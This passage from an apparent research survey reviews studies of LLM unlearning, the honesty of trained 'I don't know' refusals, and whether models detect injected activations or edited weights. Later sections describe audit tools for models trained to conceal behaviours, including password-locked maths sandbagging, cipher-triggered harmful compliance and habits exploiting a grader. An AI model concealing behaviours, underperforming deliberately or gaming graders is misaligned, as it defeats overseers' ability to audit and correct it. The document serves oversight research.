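The team's remedy also suppresses the model's own likely alternatives. One version spreads the penalty over the most probable tokens at each position, and the other samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. On WMDP, the second version lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 26% and damaged general knowledge less than NPO did (54% on MMLU, against 44%). This makes forgetting more thorough, but still nothing in the loss favours "I don't know" over an invented answer.

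### Knowledge that is only partly gone

A model can be in many states between knowing a fact and having lost it, where neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to include these states in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew and, after unlearning, gave the models statements to answer with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". Asking the models for a numerical confidence gave inaccurate results, so the researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the three options, adjusted to match actual accuracy.

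They counted a statement as known if the model chose "Yes" and the entropy over the answer options was at most 1 bit, which is the entropy when "Yes" and one other option have 50% each. They then looked for chains of related statements that still counted as known, and had a second language model judge how well the erased fact followed from them. In one case, unlearning raised the entropy for the claim that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, above the cutoff. But the model still met the criteria for two related statements, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the connection from these.

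Unlearning effectiveness here is the relative fall in the judge's score, so a drop from 5 to 2 would count as 0.6. Including the related facts lowered effectiveness by at least 20% in most tests, and by more than 30% in over half. The methods looked better when the researchers raised the confidence required to include a related fact, which means that weakly held knowledge had contributed to the inferences. Knowledge that seems gone can also sometimes be recovered, for instance by rewording the question or training the model further.

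A model in this state could correctly report that it isn't sure who created the building and still be able to work out a good guess. The most useful self-report would mention both the uncertainty and the ability to guess.

Depending on which facts are targeted, unlearning can also remove only some of what a model knows about a person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten. The average probability of the targeted answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. The probability for the other five fell only to 0.624, close to the 0.658 for answers about unrelated authors, so unlearning affected the remaining facts about the same people little more than it affected facts about anyone else. If the model then said it knew nothing about one of these authors, it would be wrong about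 half the facts.

Kim and colleagues propose using self-reports before unlearning. They ask the model what it knows about a person, break the reply into single claims, ask for further details, and use the claims that the model repeats consistently as the forget set. A false claim can pass this check if the model makes it every time. That suits the purpose, since a person may want false claims removed too, but the procedure therefore finds what the model would say rather than what it learned from its training data.

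### Moving the model towards a state of not knowing

ReVa, the remedy in *Unlearners Can Lie*, modifies RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector that has no particular meaning to the model. ReVa instead pushes them towards the state the model is in when it is about to say that it doesn't know.

To find that state, the researchers wrote 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield. They instructed an RMU-unlearned model to admit when it didn't know, recorded its activations just before each reply and averaged them. The result, r, takes the place of the random vector in the loss:

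$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta(t;x) - c\,\mathbf{r}\big\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where L(x) is the number of tokens in the text. Training took about six minutes on two graphics cards, compared with three and a half hours for refusal training.

ReVa applied after RMU produced slightly fewer initial refusals than refusal training, but they were far more stable. When ReVa was applied after BLUR, the model almost always kept refusing at the second question. The RMU version also answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, one more than the original model, so it hadn't become more likely to refuse questions in general. In a longer test with reworded follow-ups, though, its refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth. On multiple-choice questions it rarely chose "I don't know", and did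 so about as often as it chose the irrelevant sentence, so whatever ReVa taught it about its ignorance did not carry over to this form of question.

When the researchers applied ReVa to the original model without first applying RMU, accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 64.7% and the model refused only 2.4% of them. This is what we would expect if ReVa taught the model to refuse only when it lacks the knowledge. But ReVa may just have been too weak to change an intact model at all. A better test would ask the unlearned model about biology that is close to the erased material but that it still knows. If it refused those questions too, it would be responding to the topic rather than to missing knowledge.

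### Refusal without refusal training

Sun and colleagues got models to admit ignorance without showing them any examples of it. They distinguish unlearning from obfuscation, which hides a fact behind false ones. Their main example of obfuscation, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. Their own method, DF-MCQ, uses 300 to 400 generated multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to find every option equally likely:

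$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c \mid X_i)\,\big\|\,\hat{P}(c \mid X_i)\big].$$

Here X_i is a question, c is an option and P̂ is the flat distribution. The method does not require the right answers. A second term keeps the model's original choices on questions about other people.

The researchers removed ten historical figures from Llama 3.1 8B, two at a time. When asked open questions about them, the original model never refused, the WHP+ model refused 9.2% of the time, and the DF-MCQ model refused 92.7% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 12.3% for WHP+ and 88.2% for DF-MCQ. When asked where the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born, the WHP+ model answered New York, while the DF-MCQ model replied that it couldn't find any information on him.

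This is the best evidence in these studies that losing knowledge can lead a model to admit ignorance. It is weaker than it looks from the refusal rates, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused when asked to write about the person. The result shows that some amount of flattening leads to refusal, but it doesn't show that all successful unlearning does.

Other questions tested how much knowledge was left. With five options, the DF-MCQ model was right 18.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while the WHP+ model was right 36.7% of the time. Because DF-MCQ trains on multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions are a more independent test. On these, the WHP+ model said "yes" to every statement about the erased people, true or false. When forced to choose, the DF-MCQ model said "yes" to 77.6% of true statements and between 58% and 66% of false ones. It may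 have kept a little knowledge, but with only 23 true statements, the difference could easily be due to chance.

DF-MCQ also had a cost. On multiple-choice questions about related matters that the model should have kept, its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.2%.

### Making a known name unfamiliar

Sun and colleagues suggest that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for a model to make all the options equally likely. Another possible explanation for the refusals is that the training made the names unfamiliar to the model. Ferrando's team found that models have features that respond to known or unknown names, and that strengthening an "unknown" feature makes a model decline to answer.

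Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, train a model to change these features directly. At a given layer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j\in \text{known}} \max(z_j + c,\,0) \;+\; \sum_{j\in \text{unknown}} \max(-z_j + c,\,0),$$

where z_j is the strength of feature j at the last token of the name and c is a margin. The loss reaches zero once every "known" feature is below −c and every "unknown" feature is above c. Training therefore has a definite end point, which plain gradient ascent lacks.

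The researchers tested the method and its rivals on knowledge about 100 real people, stopping each method before it damaged other knowledge too much. In Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers about these people fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, compared with 56.9% for the best rival, a version of RMU. In Gemma 2 9B, they fell from 80.1% to 57.1%, compared with 71.6% for the best rival. Both models still answered about half the questions correctly, so it would have been false for them to say they knew nothing about these people.

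A second experiment helps to explain why models make up answers after other unlearning methods. The team continued gradient ascent until Llama gave as few correct answers as possible about 20 people, then looked at the same features. The "known" features had weakened somewhat, but the "unknown" features, which normally accompany not knowing, had not become more active. The activations at each name also pointed to about as many words connected with the person as before.

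If that signal also causes refusals after unlearning, models trained by Yamashita and colleagues' method should say they don't know more often. Their main scores can't confirm this, because they measure only whether a reply contains the right answer, and "I don't know" scores the same as a made-up answer.

The method is also poorly suited to removing a single fact. A model that has lost only the Eiffel Tower's location should still know its height and architect, so the name should remain familiar. If the deletion left the "known" signal in place, the model could therefore fail to acknowledge that it doesn't know the location, as happens with RMU, and invent a city instead.

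### Is a trained refusal honest?

It is debatable whether these refusals should be called honest or dishonest. Yoon and colleagues classify "I don't know" training as behavioural refusal, a policy about what the model may say. On that view, the phrase isn't a statement about what the model knows. The word "lie" also suggests an intention to deceive, which a test of refusal rates can't establish.

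*R-TOFU* (2025), which concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer, gives a more vivid example of the objection. To create training examples, the researchers prompted a model to *simulate* confused reasoning, with hesitation or logical breakdowns, that reaches no answer. A model trained on these examples would appear to search its memory and fail, but it would have learned to appear that way from the simulated reasoning. An overseer who read its reasoning could take it as strong evidence that the knowledge was gone.

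Gu and colleagues have a partial reply, because their definition of honesty requires more than refusal. The model must have lost the knowledge, acknowledge the loss, and keep acknowledging it when questioned again. Refusal training fails by this definition when accuracy stays high, and so does replacing the fact with a plausible falsehood. They also judge the result by its effect on the user, who is harmed more by a fabricated account of a dangerous drug than by an admission of ignorance, however the model came to make that admission.

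The reply justifies asking whether the statement is true, and "I don't know" is true if the model can't answer. But it doesn't show that the model says so *because* it can't answer. ReVa attaches a state of not knowing to the same kind of text that RMU has scrambled, so the model could refuse the questions it can't answer without its refusals depending on its ignorance, or the reverse. Researchers could test this by teaching half of the erased facts back to the model, with no further training on refusals. If the refusals stopped for those facts and continued for the rest, they would depend on what the model knows. Gu and colleagues say they did not study relearning in depth.

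Deletion and candour also conflict when a retrained model would invent an answer, because an unlearned model that admits ignorance then departs from the ideal that Yoon and colleagues defend. Developers who want both would need to measure them separately, comparing the unlearned model's knowledge with a retrained model's, and its admissions of ignorance with what it can and cannot answer.

The same test would work for surgical edits. When engineers use ROME to make a model say "I don't know" about a private detail, the edit is a narrow form of refusal training, and the old answer may survive in other layers. To check, they could give the edited model a multiple-choice question with the old answer and "I don't know" among the options, then repeat it with an irrelevant sentence in place of "I don't know". ReVa suggests a different target for the edit, since it changes the same kind of feed-forward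 matrix as ROME. Engineers could choose the new value v\* to match the model's state when it faces a question it can't answer, rather than to produce a phrase. For the Eiffel Tower, they would have to produce that state for questions about its location but not its height, which is difficult because ROME's key depends mainly on the tower's name.

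## Can a model notice that it has been altered?

To notice a change in itself, a model needs something to compare itself with. An edited model has no copy of its earlier weights, and it uses the edited ones for everything, including any check it makes on itself. If all of its knowledge were consistent with the answer "Rome", nothing in its computation would show that it once answered "Paris". Disturbed activations are easier to notice in principle, because the disturbance affects only some tokens and layers and may be inconsistent with the rest of the computation. Almost all the experiments on this question disturb activations rather than weights.

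The results are still somewhat relevant to surgical edits, because a ROME edit in effect adds a vector to the module's output, mainly at the Eiffel Tower's name. Keeping the original weights and adding those vectors to the activations would produce exactly the same computation. No model could distinguish the two procedures internally, because every later value would be identical.

This equivalence has two limits. If the prompt doesn't name the tower, the edit has almost no effect for the model to notice. And ROME chooses its vector to fit the subject, whereas most experiments add a vector unrelated to the conversation. Synthetic document fine-tuning is even harder to notice, because it changes many layers at once and leaves less of the old computation to conflict with the new.

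### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average for other words. The remaining vector represents the concept.
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one.
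3. While the model reads the question and answers it, add a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer.
4. Repeat the conversation without adding anything, to count false alarms.

A second model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes claims that the tested model could have inferred from its own earlier mention of the concept.

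Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. At low strengths it usually noticed nothing, and at high strengths the concept took over its replies. Sometimes it denied the injection while showing its influence. For example, with "ocean" injected, it said that it detected no thought and that the ocean remained calm.

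Random vectors were harder to detect. They had to be much larger than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100. Detection also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the share of "yes" answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. An overseer who asks an edited model a general question about tampering is closer to this case, in which the prompt gave no explanation.

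Lindsey suggests that the model might detect anomalies by checking whether its activations fit the context. Another experiment shows that such a check could use the model's earlier activations as its reference. The researchers asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If they had injected "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for thinking of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the forced answer, did not have this effect.

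The model therefore judged whether an answer was its own partly by comparing it with what it had been about to say. This check would probably not detect an edited fact, because a successful edit makes the model ready to say "Rome" before it answers, so the two match.

Models may also judge whether text has been altered simply by reading it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tampered with models' written reasoning and found that the models were only modestly good at detecting the changes. They did about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own, which gives no sign of privileged access.

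### When "yes" means nothing

The yes-or-no question fails in a smaller model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far this shifted the model's preference from "NO" towards "YES". After they corrected for its usual preference for "NO", the model seemed to detect the strongest injections at the first layer 97.3% of the time.

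They then made the same injections and asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The injections had made the model more inclined to say "YES" to any question. Its preference for "YES" rose by 3.22 units, compared with 3.19 for the question about injections, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

Hahami and colleagues got a better result with a different question. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a disturbance into its activations on one of them, and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell, with up to 83% accuracy, which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Both abilities depended on injecting at an early layer. When the injection was made at layer 11 of 32 or later, the model located the sentence no better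 than chance.

The prompt for the ten-sentence test had the model begin its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the test couldn't show whether the model would notice an injection in the first place. The model could also pick the right sentence without recognising a disturbance. The team found that the disturbance strongly drew the model's attention to the affected sentence, and a model that has to complete the word "SENTENCE" with a number might just give the number of the sentence it is attending to. Asking the model which sentence was the most interesting would help to check this. If it gave the same number, its answer in the original test would be little evidence that it had recognised a disturbance.

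In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the missing option by having models either name which of ten words carried an injection or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Gemma 3 12B named the right one in 66% of trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" in 88% of trials without one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 44% and 63%. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none. These results also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

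Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. One or two heads helped determine which word the model named, and a separate group of 32 influenced whether it named any word. When the researchers restored the group of 32 to its undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the other heads still carried information about where the change had occurred.

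### A signal that fades before the answer

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so it could act directly on the reply. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could detect the injection only through activations stored from the earlier text.

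At first, the model seemed not to detect injections. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. But when the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without. Filler text of the same length had little effect.

The team also looked at what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64, well after the layers that received the injection. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% between layers 58 and 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

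These results varied considerably with wording and model. Asking whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than describing the injection correctly, perhaps because the model can answer that question without recognising any interference. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so a shift towards "yes" is not always a report about the model itself.

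### A default answer of "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, propose a reason why the signal so often fails to reach the answer. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they identified two kinds of feature. "Gate" features in the later layers push the model towards answering "No" when there is no disturbance. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to disturbances in many different directions and weaken the gates. If enough of them respond, the model can answer "Yes".

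Interventions on the features support this account. In one set of trials, the model reported 39.5% of injections. This fell to 10.1% when the researchers kept the injection but reset the gates to their undisturbed values. When they copied the gates' disturbed values into conversations without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism, but not all of it. Later, mostly separate parts of the network identify which concept was injected, so a model may correctly report an injection but name the wrong concept.

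Gemma learned to tell the two kinds of trial apart in its later training. The base model, which hasn't had that training, claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. But later training also seems to suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

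If this mechanism handles questions about edits too, an edited model will say "no" unless the edit disturbs its activations enough to overcome the default. Its "no" would then be weak evidence that nobody had edited it.

### Eight models at chance

The strongest negative result comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reports more than 78,000 measurements on eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Ferrara gave the models ordinary benchmark questions, altered their activations, and asked whether their computation had changed. Ferrara also paired each case with a sham alteration.

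Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, the AUROC of the models' reports was 0.5007, about the 0.5 expected from guessing. Statistical tests put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. That limit applies only to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the two models tested on those pairs. The comparison of all eight models was also at chance overall, but it had just 508 pairs, and some models often failed to answer in the required format.

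Most of the failure came from models tending to give the same answer whether or not they had been altered. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B always said that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham trials. When the models' answers varied, they seemed to respond to disturbance in general. Phi-4, for example, reported a change in 58% of trials with a random disturbance but only 29.5% of trials with the targeted one.

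The activations nevertheless contained this information. A probe distinguished altered from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and it made no errors on its 48 test cases when applied to later layers. A version of Qwen that Ferrara had trained to report such changes succeeded, which shows that the scoring could recognize correct reports.

Qwen's stated confidence was somewhat informative about whether it had been altered, although its answers were not. It denied any change every time, but its average confidence in the denial was 62% after an alteration and 86% after a sham. Ranking trials by that confidence gave an AUROC of 0.647. This was the highest of eight results, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Still, an overseer might learn more from a model's confidence that nothing has changed than from the answer itself.

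### Do the results conflict?

The table compares how often models reported a disturbance, rightly or wrongly. The figures for Pearson-Vogel's team are average probabilities of "yes". Lindsey counted a report as correct only if it also named the concept, and Zou's team only if it named the right word.

| Study and model | Correct reports after a disturbance | False reports without one |
|---|---|---|
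| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | about 39% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, same model with document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Zou and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |
| Ferrara, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Ferrara, Mistral-7B | 94.9% | 89.5% |

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ferrara and Hahami's team agree that yes-or-no answers from small models carry almost no information about a disturbance. The positive yes-or-no results come from larger models, which were also told what an injection is. Lindsey added a foreign concept, while Ferrara's methods included zeroing or rescaling existing activations, and a missing piece of computation may be harder to notice than an added concept. Ferrara's main tests also altered layer 16, a depth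 at which Hahami's Llama could no longer locate disturbances.

Testing only one layer can underestimate how well a model locates a disturbance. Rubin and colleagues asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had disturbed, using vectors four times the size of a typical activation. The released base model was right 89.6% of the time when they disturbed layer 0 and 37.7% when they disturbed layer 6.

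They also tracked how the gap between the information in the model and what it could report changed during training. Early on, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe located the disturbed sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the probe's accuracy had risen only slightly, to 99.1%, but the model's answers were nearly as accurate. The model therefore became able to report the location long after it contained that information, and without the preference training that yes-or-no detection seems to need.

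This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled examples while the model was given none. A probe's success shows that a trained classifier can extract the information from the model. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, so a gap between probe and report doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding it.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the successes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that models that detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from matching changes to the input text, which suggests that the models are detecting anything unusual. If so, they would notice an edited fact only if it looked unusual.

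### Nobody seems to have asked about the weights

No one appears to have published a test in which a model with surgically edited weights is asked whether it has been edited. In one prompt in *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did ask Qwen about its weights, but they told it that they had fine-tuned them towards some concept when they had actually disturbed its activations. With the explanatory document, Qwen told disturbed from undisturbed trials with 84% accuracy under this false description, compared with 70% when the prompt described the method correctly. Since Qwen went along with the wrong description, a "yes" to a question about weights may mean only that something seems unusual.

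Models can sometimes describe traits they gained from a change to their weights. Lindsey cites work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model could describe its present behaviour this way without any evidence that it had ever behaved differently. Reporting the change itself is harder, and the models that Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned could almost never do it.

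Surgical edits leave traces that outsiders can look for. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that try to detect edited facts from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. For ROME, MEMIT and MEND, using only the ten highest probabilities instead of the top thousand changed the classifiers' F1 score, which accounts for both missed edits and false alarms, by less than five points. The information the classifiers used was therefore mostly in those ten probabilities. But Ferrara's probes found a clear signal where the models' reports had none, so a classifier's success would be a poor guide to what an edited model can report.

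Researchers could test this with the design that worked best for activations. They could make ten copies of a model, each edited to give a different landmark a new location, and ask every copy which of the ten landmarks had been altered, with "none" as an option. They would give the original model the same list. Because a ROME edit is equivalent to adding a vector, they could also add that vector to the original model at increasing strengths and record the strength at which it first reports a change. If that strength is far above the one the edit uses, the edit is too weak for the model to notice.

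## Can a model be trained to say what was changed?

Models rarely detect that they have been altered, but some can describe a behaviour they learned in fine-tuning. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. A model trained on insecure code could output "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

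Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on open models. One model learned to prefer gambles to smaller guaranteed rewards, and another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned to get the user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The researchers asked the second model, for example, whether it wrote secure or insecure code, and the third which of ten listed words it wanted the user to say. The table shows how often each model's answers matched its training.

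| Change to the model | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-one change to one matrix | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One constant vector added to the activations | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The rank-one change was made to the second feed-forward matrix of a single layer, where ROME also makes its edits. A change of that form can therefore affect both what a model does and how it describes itself. But the result for the constant vector suggests a simple explanation, which is that a constant push towards risk could make the model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The answer would then be another instance of the behaviour rather than a report about it. A ROME edit does not push the model constantly, because it acts mainly when the prompt names the edited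 subject.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, came closer to testing whether self-reports track changes to the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original or realigned versions rated themselves. The ratings moved in the right direction each time, but this may be because a model inclined to say alarming things also says them about itself.

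### Training one adapter to describe many changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to give such reports, using a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It relies on an adapter, a small set of added weights that engineers can attach to a model or remove. In the first experiment, the method worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose a topic, such as Harry Potter, and had a language model write replies in the voice of a fan.
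2. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model to write like this only when the user's message began with a secret code. Otherwise it answered normally.
3. They repeated this for 4,760 topics, each with its own copy and code.
4. They attached one adapter to 4,660 of the copies in turn and trained it to make each copy name its own topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" The copies' other weights stayed fixed.
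5. They attached the finished adapter to the 100 remaining copies and asked the same question.

The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

where M_i is a fine-tuned copy, A is the adapter, ⊕ means attaching it, q is the question and y_i is the copy's topic. Since q is the same every time, the adapter can beat a general guess only by using something in the copy itself.

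A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the true topic. With the adapter, copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 and copies of Gemma3-4B averaged 4.82. Without it, they averaged 1.21 and 1.12. The adapter did about as well as an outside model that read the copy's answers to 20 questions that each began with the secret code.

A second experiment used learned content instead of a persona. Each copy learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded a single headline without stating it, and the adapter had to produce the headline. Scores averaged 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma. Goel's team didn't test isolated facts, though, and these copies would write the story whenever asked for one in the words used in training.

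The adapters also did poorly on the kind of change they weren't trained on. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 and 1.08 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 and 1.16 on topics. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of 100 right for any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working back from a behaviour to the input that triggers it may be harder than identifying the behaviour.

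Memorisation may explain part of the narrowness. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that this kind of adapter nearly memorised its training models within 300 steps. They created extra training cases by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. The extra cases helped most when the test models had been fine-tuned differently from the training models. On a hard set of models that conceal their behaviour, however, they raised the rate of correct reports by only 4.7 percentage points.

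### Reading behaviours that models conceal

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviours. The models they used to train the adapter included some that mentioned tidal pools in any context and some that got maths questions right only when given a password. After the basic training, they also taught the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

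The main test used Llama 3.3 70B and AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours whose makers had trained them not to confess. Some had acquired the behaviour through synthetic document fine-tuning. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator that could question the model and use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. On its own, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

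The adapter was better at naming behaviours than at explaining their triggers or purposes. It led to the right diagnosis in 57.8% of runs on nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in cipher, but its reports never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploited flaws in an automatic grader. With the adapter attached, it reported 16 of 52, up from 2, but its reports never mentioned the aim of pleasing the grader.

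Shenoy's team also tested how little training would suffice. In Qwen3-14B, they replaced the adapter with a bias vector, a list of numbers added to the activations at one layer, which was the same for every fine-tuned model. This raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without any help. A rank-one adapter in one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They concluded that the adapter mostly brings out an ability the models already have.

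The argument is good for the content of the reports. One fixed vector can't encode how to translate hundreds of different weight changes into words, so the fine-tuned model must supply most of the description. But the 2.38-fold gain is smaller than it sounds. In a related test, Qwen3 models without an adapter gave correct reports less than 10% of the time, and multiplying a rate that low by 2.38 still gives less than 25%. The vector might also work by making a model more willing to mention anything odd about itself, which is useful but isn't the same as recognising a change.

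Another result suggests that the adapter reports behaviours whether or not they are changes. The researchers built each of two AuditBench behaviours into the original model before training an adapter on it. The adapter still reported these behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when they were added after its training. An adapter like this might therefore report that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome without indicating whether the model previously placed it elsewhere.

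### Describing a new fact

Chen and colleagues' Imprint Reader comes closest to reporting an edit because half of its training cases were factual, mostly statements from science and trivia benchmarks. For each fact, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on eight differently worded questions and answers, and they kept only the facts that the model could supply after fine-tuning but not before. They then temporarily added each weight change to the Reader, a second copy of Qwen3-14B, and trained all of the Reader's own weights so that it would state the fact in response to a general request. They used a similar procedure to teach it to describe changes in behaviour.

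The Reader made 100 attempts to describe each of 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours. It produced at least one correct description for 2 of the facts and 16 of the behaviours. A correct description had to state the whole fact, so "Rome" alone would have failed. Even for those two facts, an overseer would have 100 descriptions and no indication of which were correct.

The Reader's probabilities contained more information than its answers. The researchers measured the probability it assigned to the correct description with the matching weight change and with a change made for a different item of the same type. The loss was 0.1255 nats per token lower with the matching change, so each token of the correct description was about 13% more likely on average. The Reader responds to the particular change, but far too weakly to state most facts unprompted. It might do better at choosing the altered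 fact from a short list.

All of these facts were new to the model. An edit that relocated the Eiffel Tower would add a difficulty, because it would conflict with the Reader's own knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

### Changes that nobody intended

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the change and then trained the model to describe it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied the side effects of fine-tuning instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had made, often for unrelated purposes. They compared how readily each version and its original complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither.

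They also designed an adapter called DAIA, which receives the original weights' contribution to the activations and the fine-tuning's contribution separately. An ordinary introspection adapter receives the two combined. The table shows how often each method identified the right direction in models it had not trained on.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
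|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned model without an adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The adapters were far more accurate than asking the models directly, but only slightly more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and in new categories the ordinary adapter did worse than that constant answer. Accuracy alone slightly understates the adapters' performance, because a method that always gives one answer can never detect the rarer outcomes. DAIA scored 43.5 on new categories in Qwen by macro-F1, which gives each outcome equal weight, compared with 21.7 for the constant answer.

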